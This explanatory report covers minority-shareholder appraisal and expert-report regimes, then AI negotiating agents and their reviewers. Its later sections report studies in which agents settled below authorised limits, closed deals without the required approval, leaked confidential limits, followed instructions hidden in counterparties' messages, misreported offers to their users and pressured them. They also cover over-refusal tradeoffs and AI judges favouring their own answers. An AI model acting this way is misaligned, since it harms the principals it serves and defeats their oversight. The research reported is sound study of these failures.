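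Many Chinese companies listed in New York are incorporated in the Cayman Islands, including Sina, an online media group. Its chairman, Charles Chao, controlled about 61% of the votes and in July 2020 offered $41.00 a share for the rest of the company. He said he would not agree to a deal with anyone else. A special committee negotiated the price up to $43.30, but in return for a modest increase it gave up the condition that a majority of the minority shareholders approve the deal. The merger needed two-thirds of the votes, and Chao already controlled most of those, so approval was almost certain.

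In November 2025 the Cayman Grand Court decided that the shares had been worth $105.26 each. If that is right, the committee recovered $2.30 of a $64.26 shortfall. Collas Crill, a law firm that represented some of the dissenters, explains that the court gave the merger price no weight because nobody had tested the market for other buyers, and the committee had little room to bargain and had given up the minority vote. The court also disregarded the stock market price, because investors had not known about some of Sina's good news.

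That left a sum-of-the-parts valuation, which prices each of the company's holdings separately. Sina owned 29.8% of TuSimple, a self-driving truck company. TuSimple's last private financing had valued it at a little over $2 billion, and the dissenters' expert expected it to list on the stock market at more than $6 billion. The court put the chance of a listing at 80%. With those round figures, TuSimple was worth 0.8 × $6 billion + 0.2 × $2 billion, or $5.2 billion, and Sina's stake about $1.5 billion. At the financing valuation alone, the stake would have been worth about $0.6 billion.

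Sina also argued for a 42.5% discount because its shares had long traded below the value of its assets. The court refused, reasoning that part of the gap could come from poor governance and that a company should not profit from its own failings. The discount would have reduced $105.26 a share to about $60.50, still well above the deal price of $43.30. The judgment came to $1.006 billion plus interest, according to Mourant's *Sina Corporation*. This appears to cover only the excess over the deal price. Dividing the judgment by that excess gives about 16 million shares, which is consistent with the dissenters' shares being worth just over $700 million at the deal price.

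The $105.26 is a trial judge's figure. Sina appealed, and the court listed the hearing for the end of April 2026. Sina's best argument probably comes from the *Trina Solar* decision of September 2025, in which the Privy Council, the highest court for Cayman cases, rejected the idea that failing to look for other buyers after signing is a fatal flaw. According to Seymour and colleagues, the lack of such a search was the main reason the judge in *Sina* rejected the merger price. The Privy Council also said that judges should place each valuation method on a sliding scale of reliability.

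Appraisal can also go badly for dissenters. In the same month as *Sina*, the same court valued 51job, a recruitment company, at $31.11 a share, about half the merger price of $61. The dissenters, who had asked for $111.06, have appealed. At that ratio, a dissenter in the example would receive $6.63 instead of $13.00. A third result fell between the two. One Essex Court's *Grand Court in Cayman Islands delivers judgment in fair value appraisal of 58.com* describes a 2026 judgment in which the court found the merger price of $56 fair, though the dissenters had argued for $105.56. The teacher could hardly have predicted which of these results her own case would resemble.

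### Experts who write to the shareholders

All three protections would work better if shareholders heard from an expert before the vote. The US fairness opinion is a poor substitute because the bank addresses it to the board. Some other countries require an expert to advise the shareholders directly.

In Australia, a takeover target must commission an independent expert's report if the bidder holds 30% or more of it or the two companies share a director. The expert calls the offer "fair" if the price is at least what the shares are worth. An offer that is not fair can still be "reasonable" if shareholders have good reason to accept it. An Australian expert who valued the example company at $14.29 might call $13.00 not fair, but reasonable because the parent will not sell its 60% to anyone else. The teacher would learn more from that opinion than from a bank's statement that $13.00 falls within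 a range.

*The Role of Independent Expert Reports in Australian M&A Market* (Nguyen, 2018) covers 2,888 transactions between 1991 and 2013. When the expert called an offer neither fair nor reasonable, bidders raised it by 5% more than they otherwise would have. If that means five percentage points of premium over the example's $10.00 share price, it is worth 50 cents a share, or $20 million to the public holders. A fair and reasonable verdict made a deal almost 6% more likely to succeed, but an unfavourable one had no significant effect on the chance of success.

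Bidders who start too low have more room to raise their offers, so part of the 5% may have happened without the report. Nguyen tried to separate the report's effect from this one by using the *Duke* case, a court decision that changed how careful and independent experts were. The report's effect was also smaller for targets with weak bargaining power, which Nguyen inferred when the first premium was lower than the deal's features would predict. A subsidiary facing its own parent may well be such a target, so the report could be least helpful to the shareholders who most need it.

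Fairness opinions in Europe also seem to matter more when they give shareholders something they would otherwise lack. Lobe and Schenk, in *Fairness Opinions and Capital Markets*, found that the opinions created value for target shareholders in Switzerland but that investors in Germany and Austria did not consider them important. Swiss companies tend to obtain an opinion when the target's board has a conflict of interest involving the bidder, and Lobe and Schenk conclude that the expert's view then replaces the board's.

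Hong Kong gives shareholders both expert advice and a strong vote. The target's board must form a committee of non-executive directors who have no interest in the bid, and the committee must have an independent financial adviser. The adviser writes to the shareholders, stating whether the terms are fair and reasonable and recommending how to vote. If a controlling holder takes the company private through a court-approved scheme, at least 75% of the disinterested votes cast must be in favour, and the votes against may not exceed 10% of all disinterested shares. In the example, holders of slightly more than 4 million of the public's 40 million shares could block the buyout by voting against it.

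The UK moved the other way in July 2024, when its new listing rules dropped the shareholder vote on deals with a related party worth 5% or more on the regulator's size tests. Now the company's unconflicted directors approve such a deal after a sponsor (a regulator-approved adviser, usually a bank) confirms that the terms are fair and reasonable for shareholders. The parent's sale of the $50 million warehouse business would just reach the threshold, since the company's shares are worth $1 billion at $10.00 each. In Hong Kong, the same sale would require both an adviser's letter and a vote of the independent shareholders.

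In these systems, the company or its committee picks the expert, the company pays, and its managers supply the forecasts, which is barely an improvement on the US letter. There is more checking, though, because regulators license or approve the experts, and in Australia and Hong Kong shareholders see the experts' reasoning before they decide.

The jurisdictions differ most on whether the expert can stop a deal. Experts in Australia and Hong Kong, like a US bank, cannot stop an offer, but they can tell shareholders that it is bad. A UK sponsor can stop a related-party deal by declining to confirm the terms, but shareholders see only the deals that the sponsor lets through, and they no longer vote on them.

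## Deals negotiated by AI agents and the human who might approve them

Committees and their banks usually have weeks or months to study a deal because people take that long to negotiate one. A negotiating agent, an AI system that bargains for a principal, works much faster and can run many negotiations at once. Most of these agents run on large language models (LLMs), which generate text and can also operate software that sends and accepts offers. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers.

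### Stronger models get better prices

In December 2025, 69 employees of the AI company Anthropic let its Claude models buy and sell their belongings for a week. As Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes, Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what to trade and at what price. Each agent had $100 to spend, and the agents posted items, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

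Anthropic also ran three simulated versions of the market, and in two of them it gave randomly chosen employees a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. An item would therefore cost about $5 more if the stronger model sold it to the weaker one than if the weaker model sold it to the stronger one. That difference is a quarter of the average price of $20.05.

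The employees did not notice the difference, rating the stronger model's deals 4.05 and the weaker model's 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. This was a friendly market for cheap goods among colleagues, so the result is weak evidence about how agents would behave with more money at stake.

The gap also appears in simulations with older models. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) reports that buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more, and sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14% of their profit.

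Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between agents built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller bargained over a quantity and a total payment, and only the buyer knew how well the product was likely to sell. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle group did so in 0.6%, and the strongest never did. A firm can catch such contracts with a simple program that calculates its profit.

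A poor share of the gains is harder to catch. When strong models from different companies bargained, sellers using Google's model kept 48% of the gains and sellers using Alibaba's Qwen kept 27%, although Qwen's model was highly capable. On a contract that creates $10,000 of gains, the first seller would keep $4,800 and the second $2,700. Both sellers would profit, so both contracts would pass the check.

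### Agents that exceed their instructions

In an example from Stanford HAI, a simulated buyer had a budget of $500 for an iPhone. The buyer's agent negotiated the usual price of about $1,000 down to $900 and bought the phone.

Dylan Liu's *Faithful Delegates?* (2026) tested this kind of failure by putting 17 models through 1,435 simulated disputes and sales, such as refunds and medical bills. Each agent had a limit it must never go below and a higher figure at which it could accept without asking. Between the two, it had to ask first. For example, a customer might let the agent accept a credit of $180 or more, require it to ask about anything from $145 to $180, and forbid anything lower.

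Depending on the model, the agents settled below the limit in 1% to 26% of cases, accepted a deal or shared a protected document without the required approval in 2% to 23%, and revealed the limit to the other side in 2% to 80%. In a dispute over a bill, one agent asked for $165 but wrote that the customer would complain to the regulator unless they could agree on at least $145. The deal closed at $145. Across all the models, 48% of the agreements involved at least one breach of the agent's duties.

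Some simulated counterparties also hid instructions in their messages, such as a fake compliance check that required a passport number. The models followed these instructions in 5% to 57% of cases.

Liu tested only models that anyone can download, not the leading commercial ones. The simulated counterparty also exploited every disclosed limit, which real counterparties often fail to do, so the best agents would probably do better than these figures suggest. But Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 frontier models and found loyalty problems in them too. Some refused too many legitimate requests. Even with special instructions to stay loyal, a Claude Sonnet model harmed its principal's interests in 19.4% of tests. Measures that reduced leaks generally made the agents refuse more often.

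### Why the principal cannot judge the deal

Suppose a furniture maker signs 400 small supply contracts a year, and one employee spends 1,800 hours approving them, or four and a half hours on each. If agents make it easy to renegotiate every purchase, the number of contracts could rise to 10,000, and the employee would have about 11 minutes for each.

Hiring more people to study the contracts would cost more than it saved. If the average contract is worth $5,000 and a weaker agent overpays by 2%, the loss is $100. A two-hour study at $60 an hour costs $120, so it would lose money even if it recovered the full $100. The teacher with 400 shares has the same problem with a merger, while the furniture maker has it 10,000 times a year.

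The employee may also stop paying attention to the requests. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* reports that this sometimes happens to people who have to approve an AI system's actions one by one.

Reading the agent's reasons for accepting a price may not help much, because they are also generated text and may not match how the model reached the decision. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, warn that messages between agents can drift into forms that people cannot follow. They also observe that agents do best in fields such as programming, where software can test the result at once, and struggle in fields such as law, where a qualified person has to judge it. A contract needs both kinds of check. Anyone can compare its price with a limit, but a bad liability clause may go unnoticed until something goes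 wrong.

### Whom the agent serves

A negotiating agent acts on its user's behalf, but another company made the model, and a third may run the marketplace where the agent bargains. Suppose the marketplace charges sellers 5% of each sale and also supplies the buyers' agents. It earns $50 if the agent pays $1,000, $45 if the agent gets the price down to $900, and nothing if the agent walks away. The marketplace has the same conflict of interest as a bank whose fee depends on the deal closing, and it also designs the agent that negotiates.

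The user might never see the effect of such a conflict. Liang and Xu gave each agent a figure for how much it would lose from delay. Differences in these figures explained 90% of the variation that the experiment's design produced in how the two sides split the gains. A company that writes an agent's hidden instructions could therefore move money between buyer and seller by changing one number.

Their experiments show only that this is possible. A bias can also be unintentional. With the same instructions, buyers kept 40% of the gains when both sides used an OpenAI model and 70% when both used Qwen. A company could favour one side of the market without knowing it, and its customers would find out only by comparing many deals.

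*Loyal Agents* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 10,298 cases, some of which test whether outside influence distorts an agent's financial or shopping advice.

### When an agent's agreement binds its user

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, gives three main ways an agent's agreement can bind a principal. An agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it to act. It has apparent authority when the other side reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that it may act. And a principal who learns of an unauthorised deal can ratify it, in words or by keeping the benefits.

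The table applies these rules to the iPhone, assuming that courts treat software much like a human agent.

| What happens | Does the deal bind the buyer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays $480. | Yes | Actual authority |
| The agent pays $900, and the seller sees only an offer from the buyer's registered account. | Probably | Apparent authority |
| The agent pays $900, although the marketplace told sellers that the buyer must approve anything over $500. | Probably not | The seller had no good reason to rely on the agent. |
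| After the unapproved $900 purchase, the buyer learns the price and keeps the phone. | Yes | Ratification |

The main uncertainty is whether the law would treat an AI system as an agent. The commentary to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, not as a legal agent. This may bind users more often, since a person cannot easily disown a tool. Nearly all US states have also adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets two programs form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong fare information from its chatbot and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

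Courts have rules to start from but have rarely applied them to software that bargains. Anthropic therefore slightly overstates the gap when it writes that legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet". It is unclear what a seller "reasonably believes" when the seller is also using an agent. It is also unclear who bears the loss when a hidden instruction from a third party makes the agent accept a deal, or when the model's maker should pay.

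If the marketplace tells every counterparty that no deal is final until a human approver accepts it, the agent is much less likely to bind the principal by mistake. But her approval can also ratify a deal in which the agent exceeded its instructions. Ratification normally requires knowledge of the material facts, much as a Delaware vote must be informed, so the principal might escape the deal if the file she reviewed was misleading. If she had her own authority to sign, though, the principal would probably be bound even if the file left out material facts, unless the other side caused the error.

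### Choosing and paying the reviewer

Suppose the furniture maker hires an outside reviewer who takes no part in the bargaining and can approve or refuse each contract. The same questions about appointment, pay, information, power and checking apply to her as to a committee or a bank.

The company that sells the negotiating agent could easily include human reviewers in the subscription. It would then choose the people who judge its product, and it has little reason to pick reviewers who often refuse to approve deals. The furniture maker's purchasing manager is not much better if he bought the agent and reports its savings to his boss. The same problem arises when a parent's board picks the committee, and AI does nothing to weaken it. The furniture maker can avoid it by hiring a reviewer who has no business with the agent's vendor or the marketplace.

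Payment on completion also creates the same problem here, since a reviewer who earns a fee only for approved contracts loses money whenever she refuses one. The usual remedy, a flat fee, works less well for her than for a committee's bank. The bank has one deal to study, but a reviewer who earns $10 for each of 10,000 contracts makes $60 an hour if she spends ten minutes on each and $300 an hour if she spends two. Approving is also quicker than refusing, because a refusal needs a reason and brings the contract back for another round. Paying her by the hour removes the incentive to hurry, though the furniture maker still has to pay for her time.

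### The agent's file and the full record

The reviewer's biggest new weakness is that the agent that negotiated the deal may also write the file she relies on. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 simulated negotiations with eight models. In some, another AI system played a user whom the agent could consult in private. This simulated user had to consent before a deal closed but did not see the messages between the two negotiating agents.

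The agents misreported the bargaining to their users in about 13% of these runs. One typical error was to report an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48. In another run, an agent urged its user to accept because the seller would not lower the price, although the seller had never said so. The rate ranged from 1.3% for the GPT-5.6 Terra model to 46% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Misreporting did not bring the agents better results, so it looks more like error than strategy. (An AI system classified the behaviour, so the rates are approximate.)

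If the furniture maker used the average model, its reviewer would receive about 1,300 files a year containing a false statement or an important omission. With the best model, the reviewer would receive about 130. UOP's outside directors also had incomplete information, because they made their decision without seeing Signal's study.

Complete records could greatly reduce this problem. Software can keep every offer and message, whereas Cloudflare's committee members let many of theirs disappear. Liu counted breaches by running fixed rules over the logs, without a human or AI judge, although the rules miss secrets that an agent reveals in a paraphrase. A similar program could flag a price below the limit, a missing consent or an offer in the file that does not match the log. The reviewer could then spend her 11 minutes on questions that need judgment, such as whether the company needs the goods.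 At Anthropic, an agent bought an employee the same snowboard he already owned, a mistake that anyone who knew him might have caught.

The log would also record each refusal, so researchers could learn how often reviewers reject deals and what they reject, which no study of fairness opinions could show. But the log can't show the other side's private limit, so a reviewer at the furniture maker would know no more than Avangrid's shareholders did about how much better a price the negotiator could have gotten. The log helps only if the vendor cannot edit it and the agents have no other way to communicate. Reid and colleagues list hidden coordination between agents as a risk.

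### A veto that comes too late

Giving the reviewer a real veto is easy, because software can withhold the company's signature until she approves. *GAIA* (Zhao and Li, 2025) proposes such a design. In one example, an agent may discuss prices from $50,000 to $60,000 but must turn to a human if the supplier asks for $62,000. The software also checks each draft message for binding language before the agent sends it. Zhao and Li explain how to evaluate the design, but they have not tested it in use.

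Liu tried a simpler guard on one model. It removed nearly all the unauthorised agreements but did not significantly increase the number of cases the agent handled properly, because the agent still gave away confidential facts in its messages. A veto has the same limit. If the agent has already revealed that the customer would take $145, the other side will still know this after a reviewer rejects a deal at that price.

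The right to veto a deal also does little if the person who holds it never uses it. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, agents with an active user earned 13.7% more on average than agents that worked alone from written instructions. The gain disappeared when the user had the same power of consent but answered every question with "I'll leave it to you". Agents whose user took part only in a conversation before the bargaining got about half the gain. So a reviewer may add more by helping to set the limits at the start than by signing at the end, although the users were simulated and are only a rough guide to what people would do.

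Anthropic moved in this direction with its programming tool, where users can now review a whole plan before work begins instead of approving every step. The furniture maker could similarly approve the agent's limits and review only unusual contracts. But this relies on the agent keeping to its limits, which Liu's agents often failed to do unless a program enforced them.

### Reviewers who listen to the machine

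An agent that sends a contract for approval can also argue for it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In the first study, people rated their agreement with a UK policy on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The AI systems shifted their ratings 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did, although the debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win £1,000. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap.

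The AI systems seem to have been more persuasive than the coached debaters because they made more claims. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, in messages averaging 294 words. When the researchers made AI write at human length and speed, it made only about 12 claims and lost its advantage. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People could hardly tell which partners were giving them false information.

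AI also increased charitable giving more than professional fundraisers did. Compared with a control group, people gave 6.6 pence more of a £1 bonus after talking to fundraisers and 21.3 pence more after talking to AI. The effects on opinions mostly faded over five to ten months, from 12.9 points to 1.9 for AI, but a reviewer who approves a deal the same day would decide before that happens.

These results may not carry over fully to contracts. The participants were online volunteers discussing public policy or charity, and the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade them. A professional who has been given a price limit can check the AI's argument against it. But in experiments by Pan and colleagues, agents sometimes pressured their own users without being told to. One warned that it would finalise a deal unless the user objected within two minutes, though the game had no time limit.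 The reviewer would be safer if the agent could send her only a short form and the log.

People can also defer to AI advice when nobody is pressuring them to accept it. In five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. They accepted wrong advice more often when it was hard to check, and less often when they could earn more for a correct answer. This fits the calculation for the 11-minute review, in which checking is hard and the reviewer gains nothing from being right.

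Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with the losses mainly in decision-making tasks. When people were better than the AI at a task, though, the combination tended to outperform both. The experiments mostly used older systems, but they suggest giving the reviewer questions she can answer better than the agent, such as what the company needs, rather than asking her to redo the agent's price calculations.

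### Checking the reviewer

Shareholders who lose $2 a share on 40 million shares can find lawyers to sue, but a $100 overpayment on a furniture part is too small to sue over. Because no court will examine the reviewer's work as the Court of Chancery examined Cloudflare's committee, the furniture maker has to arrange for someone to check that work.

The logs make a second check affordable. Each year, someone other than the reviewer could study 50 randomly chosen approved contracts for two hours each, which would cost $6,000 at $60 an hour. If 10% of the approved contracts contained a breach visible in the log, the sample would almost certainly include at least one. If only 2% did, the chance would be about 64%. The furniture maker should not let the reviewer or the agent's vendor choose who does the second check, for the same reason that neither should choose the reviewer.

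## Whether an AI reviewer can be independent of the AI that negotiated

The furniture maker's human reviewer has 11 minutes for each of 10,000 contracts a year. An AI reviewer is a system, separate from the negotiating agent, that recommends or decides whether to accept a deal. It could read every clause of all 10,000 contracts. At an assumed 50 cents a contract, a year of AI reviews would cost $5,000, compared with $108,000 for the employee's 1,800 hours at $60 an hour. The AI review would pay for itself if it recovered a $100 overpayment on one contract in every 200.

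The AI reviewer also has no board seat or fees to protect. The professor on the example company's committee knows that the parent can vote him off the board, and a bank knows who will be able to hire it after the deal. But the company that sells the model has a business to protect, and a customer tired of refusals can switch to a more agreeable product.

The best argument for an AI reviewer is that the furniture maker can test it by running it on thousands of contracts with known faults and counting the faults it misses. By contrast, nobody could rerun the Southern Peru negotiation with a different committee, and nobody knows how many bad deals a given bank would have approved.

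### Forecasting whether a merger will close

Some of the best evidence on how well AI systems understand large deals comes from merger arbitrage, in which investors buy a target's shares after a deal is announced. They make a small profit if the deal closes and usually lose money if it collapses, so they need a good estimate of the chance of closing.

Jajal, Mucha and colleagues (2026) built an AI system for this job, which they describe in *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models*. Twelve AI agents search company filings, shareholder lists, records of past deals and expert commentary, and a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o turns their notes into probabilities. The researchers trained that model on 1,244 earlier deals with known outcomes and tested it on 404 large deals in 42 countries, announced between February and December 2025.

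The researchers graded the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, so lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the deal turns out well for the target's shareholders (0.2 × 0.2) and 0.64 if it turns out badly (0.8 × 0.8). Because about 84% of the deals closed, they gave good and bad outcomes equal total weight. With that weighting, a forecaster who always answered 50% would score 0.25, and one who always answered 84% would score about 0.37.

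The trained system scored 0.151, compared with 0.199 for probabilities the researchers derived from market prices. General-purpose models from leading companies, given the same notes, scored between 0.201 and 0.259, and the weakest did slightly worse than answering 50% every time. So the good result depended on the special training. One training step taught the model which early facts had turned out to matter in each past deal, and without that step the score was 0.183.

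Training a model to judge whether a price is fair would be much harder than training one to predict whether a merger will close. People usually know within months whether a merger closed, but they never learn for certain whether the price was fair, so a model has no comparable record to learn from.

The two questions can also have very different answers. A forecaster who gave Signal's purchase of UOP a 95% chance of winning the minority's vote at $21 would have been right, although Signal's directors on the UOP board thought the shares were a good buy at up to $24. In the example, the parent's $13.00 offer is likely to close whether the shares are worth $12 or $16, if enough public holders expect the price to fall back to $10.00 without it.

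The system's worst forecasts had something in common with the UOP vote as well. The researchers had GPT-5 sort the 100 largest errors by cause. It attributed 60 of them to facts that were missing from the notes, out of date or wrong, and 20 to facts that the model had but gave too little weight. In one case the system gave a 98% chance of success to a deal that failed, because the notes left out the terms of the tender offer, including a requirement that holders of two-thirds of the shares accept. The system's written reports covered 50.2% of the main risks and safeguards that an analyst could have found around the day of the announcement, up from 21.5% before training. (GPT-5 also wrote the checklists and did the marking, so these figures are approximate.)

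AI systems may also be least reliable on unusual documents. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (Lucau and Voicu, 2026) gave six models 15 Romanian law proposals and asked each to write the most likely official justification. An AI judge rated the best three models above 4.6 out of 5 for closeness to the real documents. They did well on standard proposals, such as those that put European Union directives into national law, but invented plausible-sounding reasons for politically unusual ones. If contracts follow the same pattern, a reviewer that does well on routine supply terms could still miss the one strange clause that the furniture maker most needs it to catch.

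### Two reviewers with the same exam mark

Delaware judges test a director's independence by looking for money, friendship or fear that might affect the decision. An AI reviewer with none of these can still be a poor check if its errors are correlated with the negotiator's, meaning that it tends to make mistakes on the same deals.

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the furniture maker's contracts, or 500 a year, carry a harmful term when they reach the reviewer. A reviewer that misses 20% of them lets through 100, or 1% of all contracts. A reviewer that shares the negotiating agent's blind spots and misses 70% lets through 350, or 3.5% of all contracts. If each harmful term costs $1,000, the second reviewer's additional misses cost the company $250,000 a year.

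The two reviewers might get the same score on an ordinary test. Suppose suppliers propose 2,000 contracts with a harmful term, and the agent gets the term removed from 1,500 of them. If the furniture maker tests both reviewers on all 2,000 contracts as first proposed, and each misses the term in 400, both score 80%. The first reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, so 100 of them fall among the 500 contracts that the agent got wrong. The second reviewer makes 350 of its 400 mistakes on those 500 contracts. It catches the term in nearly all of the other 1,500, but that doesn't help the furniture maker because the agent has already removed the term from those.

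The company therefore needs to know how often a reviewer flags the contracts that the company's own agent got wrong. Vendors are unlikely to publish that rate, because it depends on which agent the customer uses.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared errors. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

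The researchers also estimated how much each feature of a pair of models affected this rate, holding the others constant. In the first set, two models from the same company matched 2.2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. Accuracy had a much larger effect, with two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matching about 13.5 points more often than two average ones. In the second set, coming from the same company added 6.6 points and having the same underlying design added 7.6, both more than the 5 points for accuracy.

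This is awkward for the furniture maker, which wants both a strong negotiator and a strong reviewer. Models have become much more accurate since this study, so today's best ones may overlap even more, though the trend may not be linear.

A brand name doesn't always show where a model came from either. A Google model and one from Writer, a smaller company, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A customer who hired one to check the other would have received nearly the same opinion from both.

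Kim and colleagues then used one model to mark another's answers. The marker approved a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake, so it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own maker. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked some of their correct answers as wrong. A company that uses a cheaper, weaker model to check its negotiating agent should therefore expect the reviewer to refuse some good contracts.

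Similar results appear in law and science. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. There were six that all four models missed. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, both tended to be confident in it. That comparison was small and exploratory, but it is a reason not to treat agreement between two companies' models as proof that a contract is sound.

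These percentages cannot replace the invented 70% in the furniture maker's arithmetic, because they measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. A reviewer's miss rate depends on how often it fails when the negotiator has failed. Exam questions also include tempting wrong options, which contracts do not. The studies make it likely that two models will miss some of the same problems, but a company would have to measure how often this happens on its own contracts.

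### Preferring its own kind of answer

A model that judges other models' work may also favour its own. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports that by 2023, early work had found that AI judges agreed closely with people but favoured long answers and their own.

Much of the early evidence was ambiguous, because a judge that rates its own answers highly may have written better ones. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addressed this by comparing the judge's score for its own answer with a trusted reference score for the same answer.

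With corrections of this kind, the preference is usually small, and some models do not have it. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers and those of other models from the same company. Weaker Claude models showed almost no preference for their own answers, and a small Llama model underrated its own. The effect was about as large as a 0.02 difference in score between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so it could decide a close contest but would not hide a serious fault. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two of three judges favoured their own family of models, by 3.8% and 2.6%, and the third was 2.8% harder on its own family than the other judges were.

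More recent evidence on medical questions is less reassuring. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every AI judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer. Even a Qwen model whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments did this. The researchers saw this with the models' names hidden, so they think the judges prefer answers that resemble their own, whether or not the judges recognise who wrote them.

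Hiding the negotiating agent's name from the reviewer will not help much with contracts. The agent writes the file and some of the clauses, and its reasoning may look natural to a reviewer built on the same model, which would have reasoned the same way. This may also apply to the supplier's clauses if the supplier's agent runs on that model. Banks that judge the fairness of a deal they helped design have a similar problem.

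A board can ask a banker which clients paid her and ask a director about his personal ties. Lucau and Voicu point out that a user can judge a human adviser by her record and affiliations but cannot inspect the data and training that shaped a model. They add that an AI judge may miss the most common failures of commercial models if all of them learned from similar material. They do not test this argument, but the results on correlated errors support it. A vendor could disclose which model its product uses, much as FINRA's Rule 5150 makes banks disclose their clients. Disclosure would warn customers about obvious overlap, but they would have to measure any other overlap.

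### Krafton's chatbot

Chatbots also tend to agree with the person asking, which AI researchers call sycophancy. Even an accurate chatbot can mislead someone who asks about only one side of an issue, as the Cloudflare committee member did when asking only about the benefits of founder control. In a 2026 Delaware case, a chief executive went further and acted on a chatbot's plan.

Krafton, a South Korean video game company, bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million, plus up to $250 million more if the studio's games sold well. The studio's two founders and its chief executive, Ted Gill, kept control of its operations, and Krafton could dismiss them only for serious misconduct. Once revenue passed $69.8 million, Krafton would owe $3.12 for every further dollar until the extra payment reached its limit, so it would lose money on each additional sale in that range.

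The facts come from the trial judge's opinion in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc.* (Will, 2026). In May 2025, Krafton's finance team forecast that releasing the studio's next game, *Subnautica 2*, in August would result in a payment of about $192 million. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, feared that people would see him as a "pushover". On June 2, Krafton's head of corporate development warned him that dismissing the studio's leaders would probably not cancel the payment and could lead to a lawsuit.

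Kim then consulted ChatGPT, which also told him that the payment would be "difficult to cancel". At the chatbot's suggestion, he set up a task force, Project X, to negotiate a smaller payment or take over the studio. When he asked what to do if there was no deal, the chatbot wrote a strategy that included locking down the studio's access to the online stores that sell its games, preparing material for a legal defence and telling the public that Krafton was protecting quality and fans' trust.

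Krafton followed most of this plan over the next month. It blocked the studio from publishing the game and posted a message to fans that falsely claimed the founders were considering returning to lead the game's development. On July 1 it fired all three leaders, on the grounds that they meant to release the game too early.

Will ruled on March 16, 2026, that Krafton had broken the purchase agreement. She called its later justifications for the dismissals pretextual, restored Gill as chief executive and extended the period for earning the payment by the length of his absence. The parties settled the rest of the case in July. According to Wilson's *Krafton settles Subnautica 2 lawsuit*, Gill stepped down again under the settlement, and the game's developers will receive much larger bonuses.

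Krafton lost because it broke a contract, and it would have lost even if a human consultant had written the same plan. The case is also weak evidence of sycophancy, because the chatbot's first answer was accurate and unwelcome, and matched the warning from Kim's colleague. Kim deleted that conversation, so nobody can check how he worded his question.

The case is more useful for showing how easily a principal can get around an adviser that cannot refuse him. Kim got an unwelcome answer to one question, so he asked another. A board can do the same by going to a second bank, but that takes time and money, while asking a chatbot again takes a minute and costs almost nothing. If the furniture maker's purchasing manager can reword his request until the AI reviewer approves a contract, the approval means very little. The company would need to set the reviewer's instructions in advance, keep the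 manager from changing them, and record every request, including refused ones.

Those records may later reach a court. According to Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies*, an executive's exchanges with an AI tool may not be legally protected as a lawyer's advice is, so the other side could obtain them as evidence. Tom's Hardware's *South Korean company following ChatGPT management advice forced to backtrack by court* adds that US law expects directors and officers to use independent human judgment and not to hand good-faith decisions to AI. That expectation would not stop a company from using an AI reviewer, but it suggests that a person should remain accountable for the reviewer's decisions.

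### Hiring a reviewer from a different maker

The most obvious way to make an AI reviewer independent is to buy it from a different company than the one that supplied the negotiating AI. This is like choosing a director or a bank with no ties to the controlling stockholder.

An AI reviewer is better made by a different company than the negotiating agent, because a vendor should not judge its own product. This separation should also reduce the preference that GPT and Claude judges showed for models from their own company.

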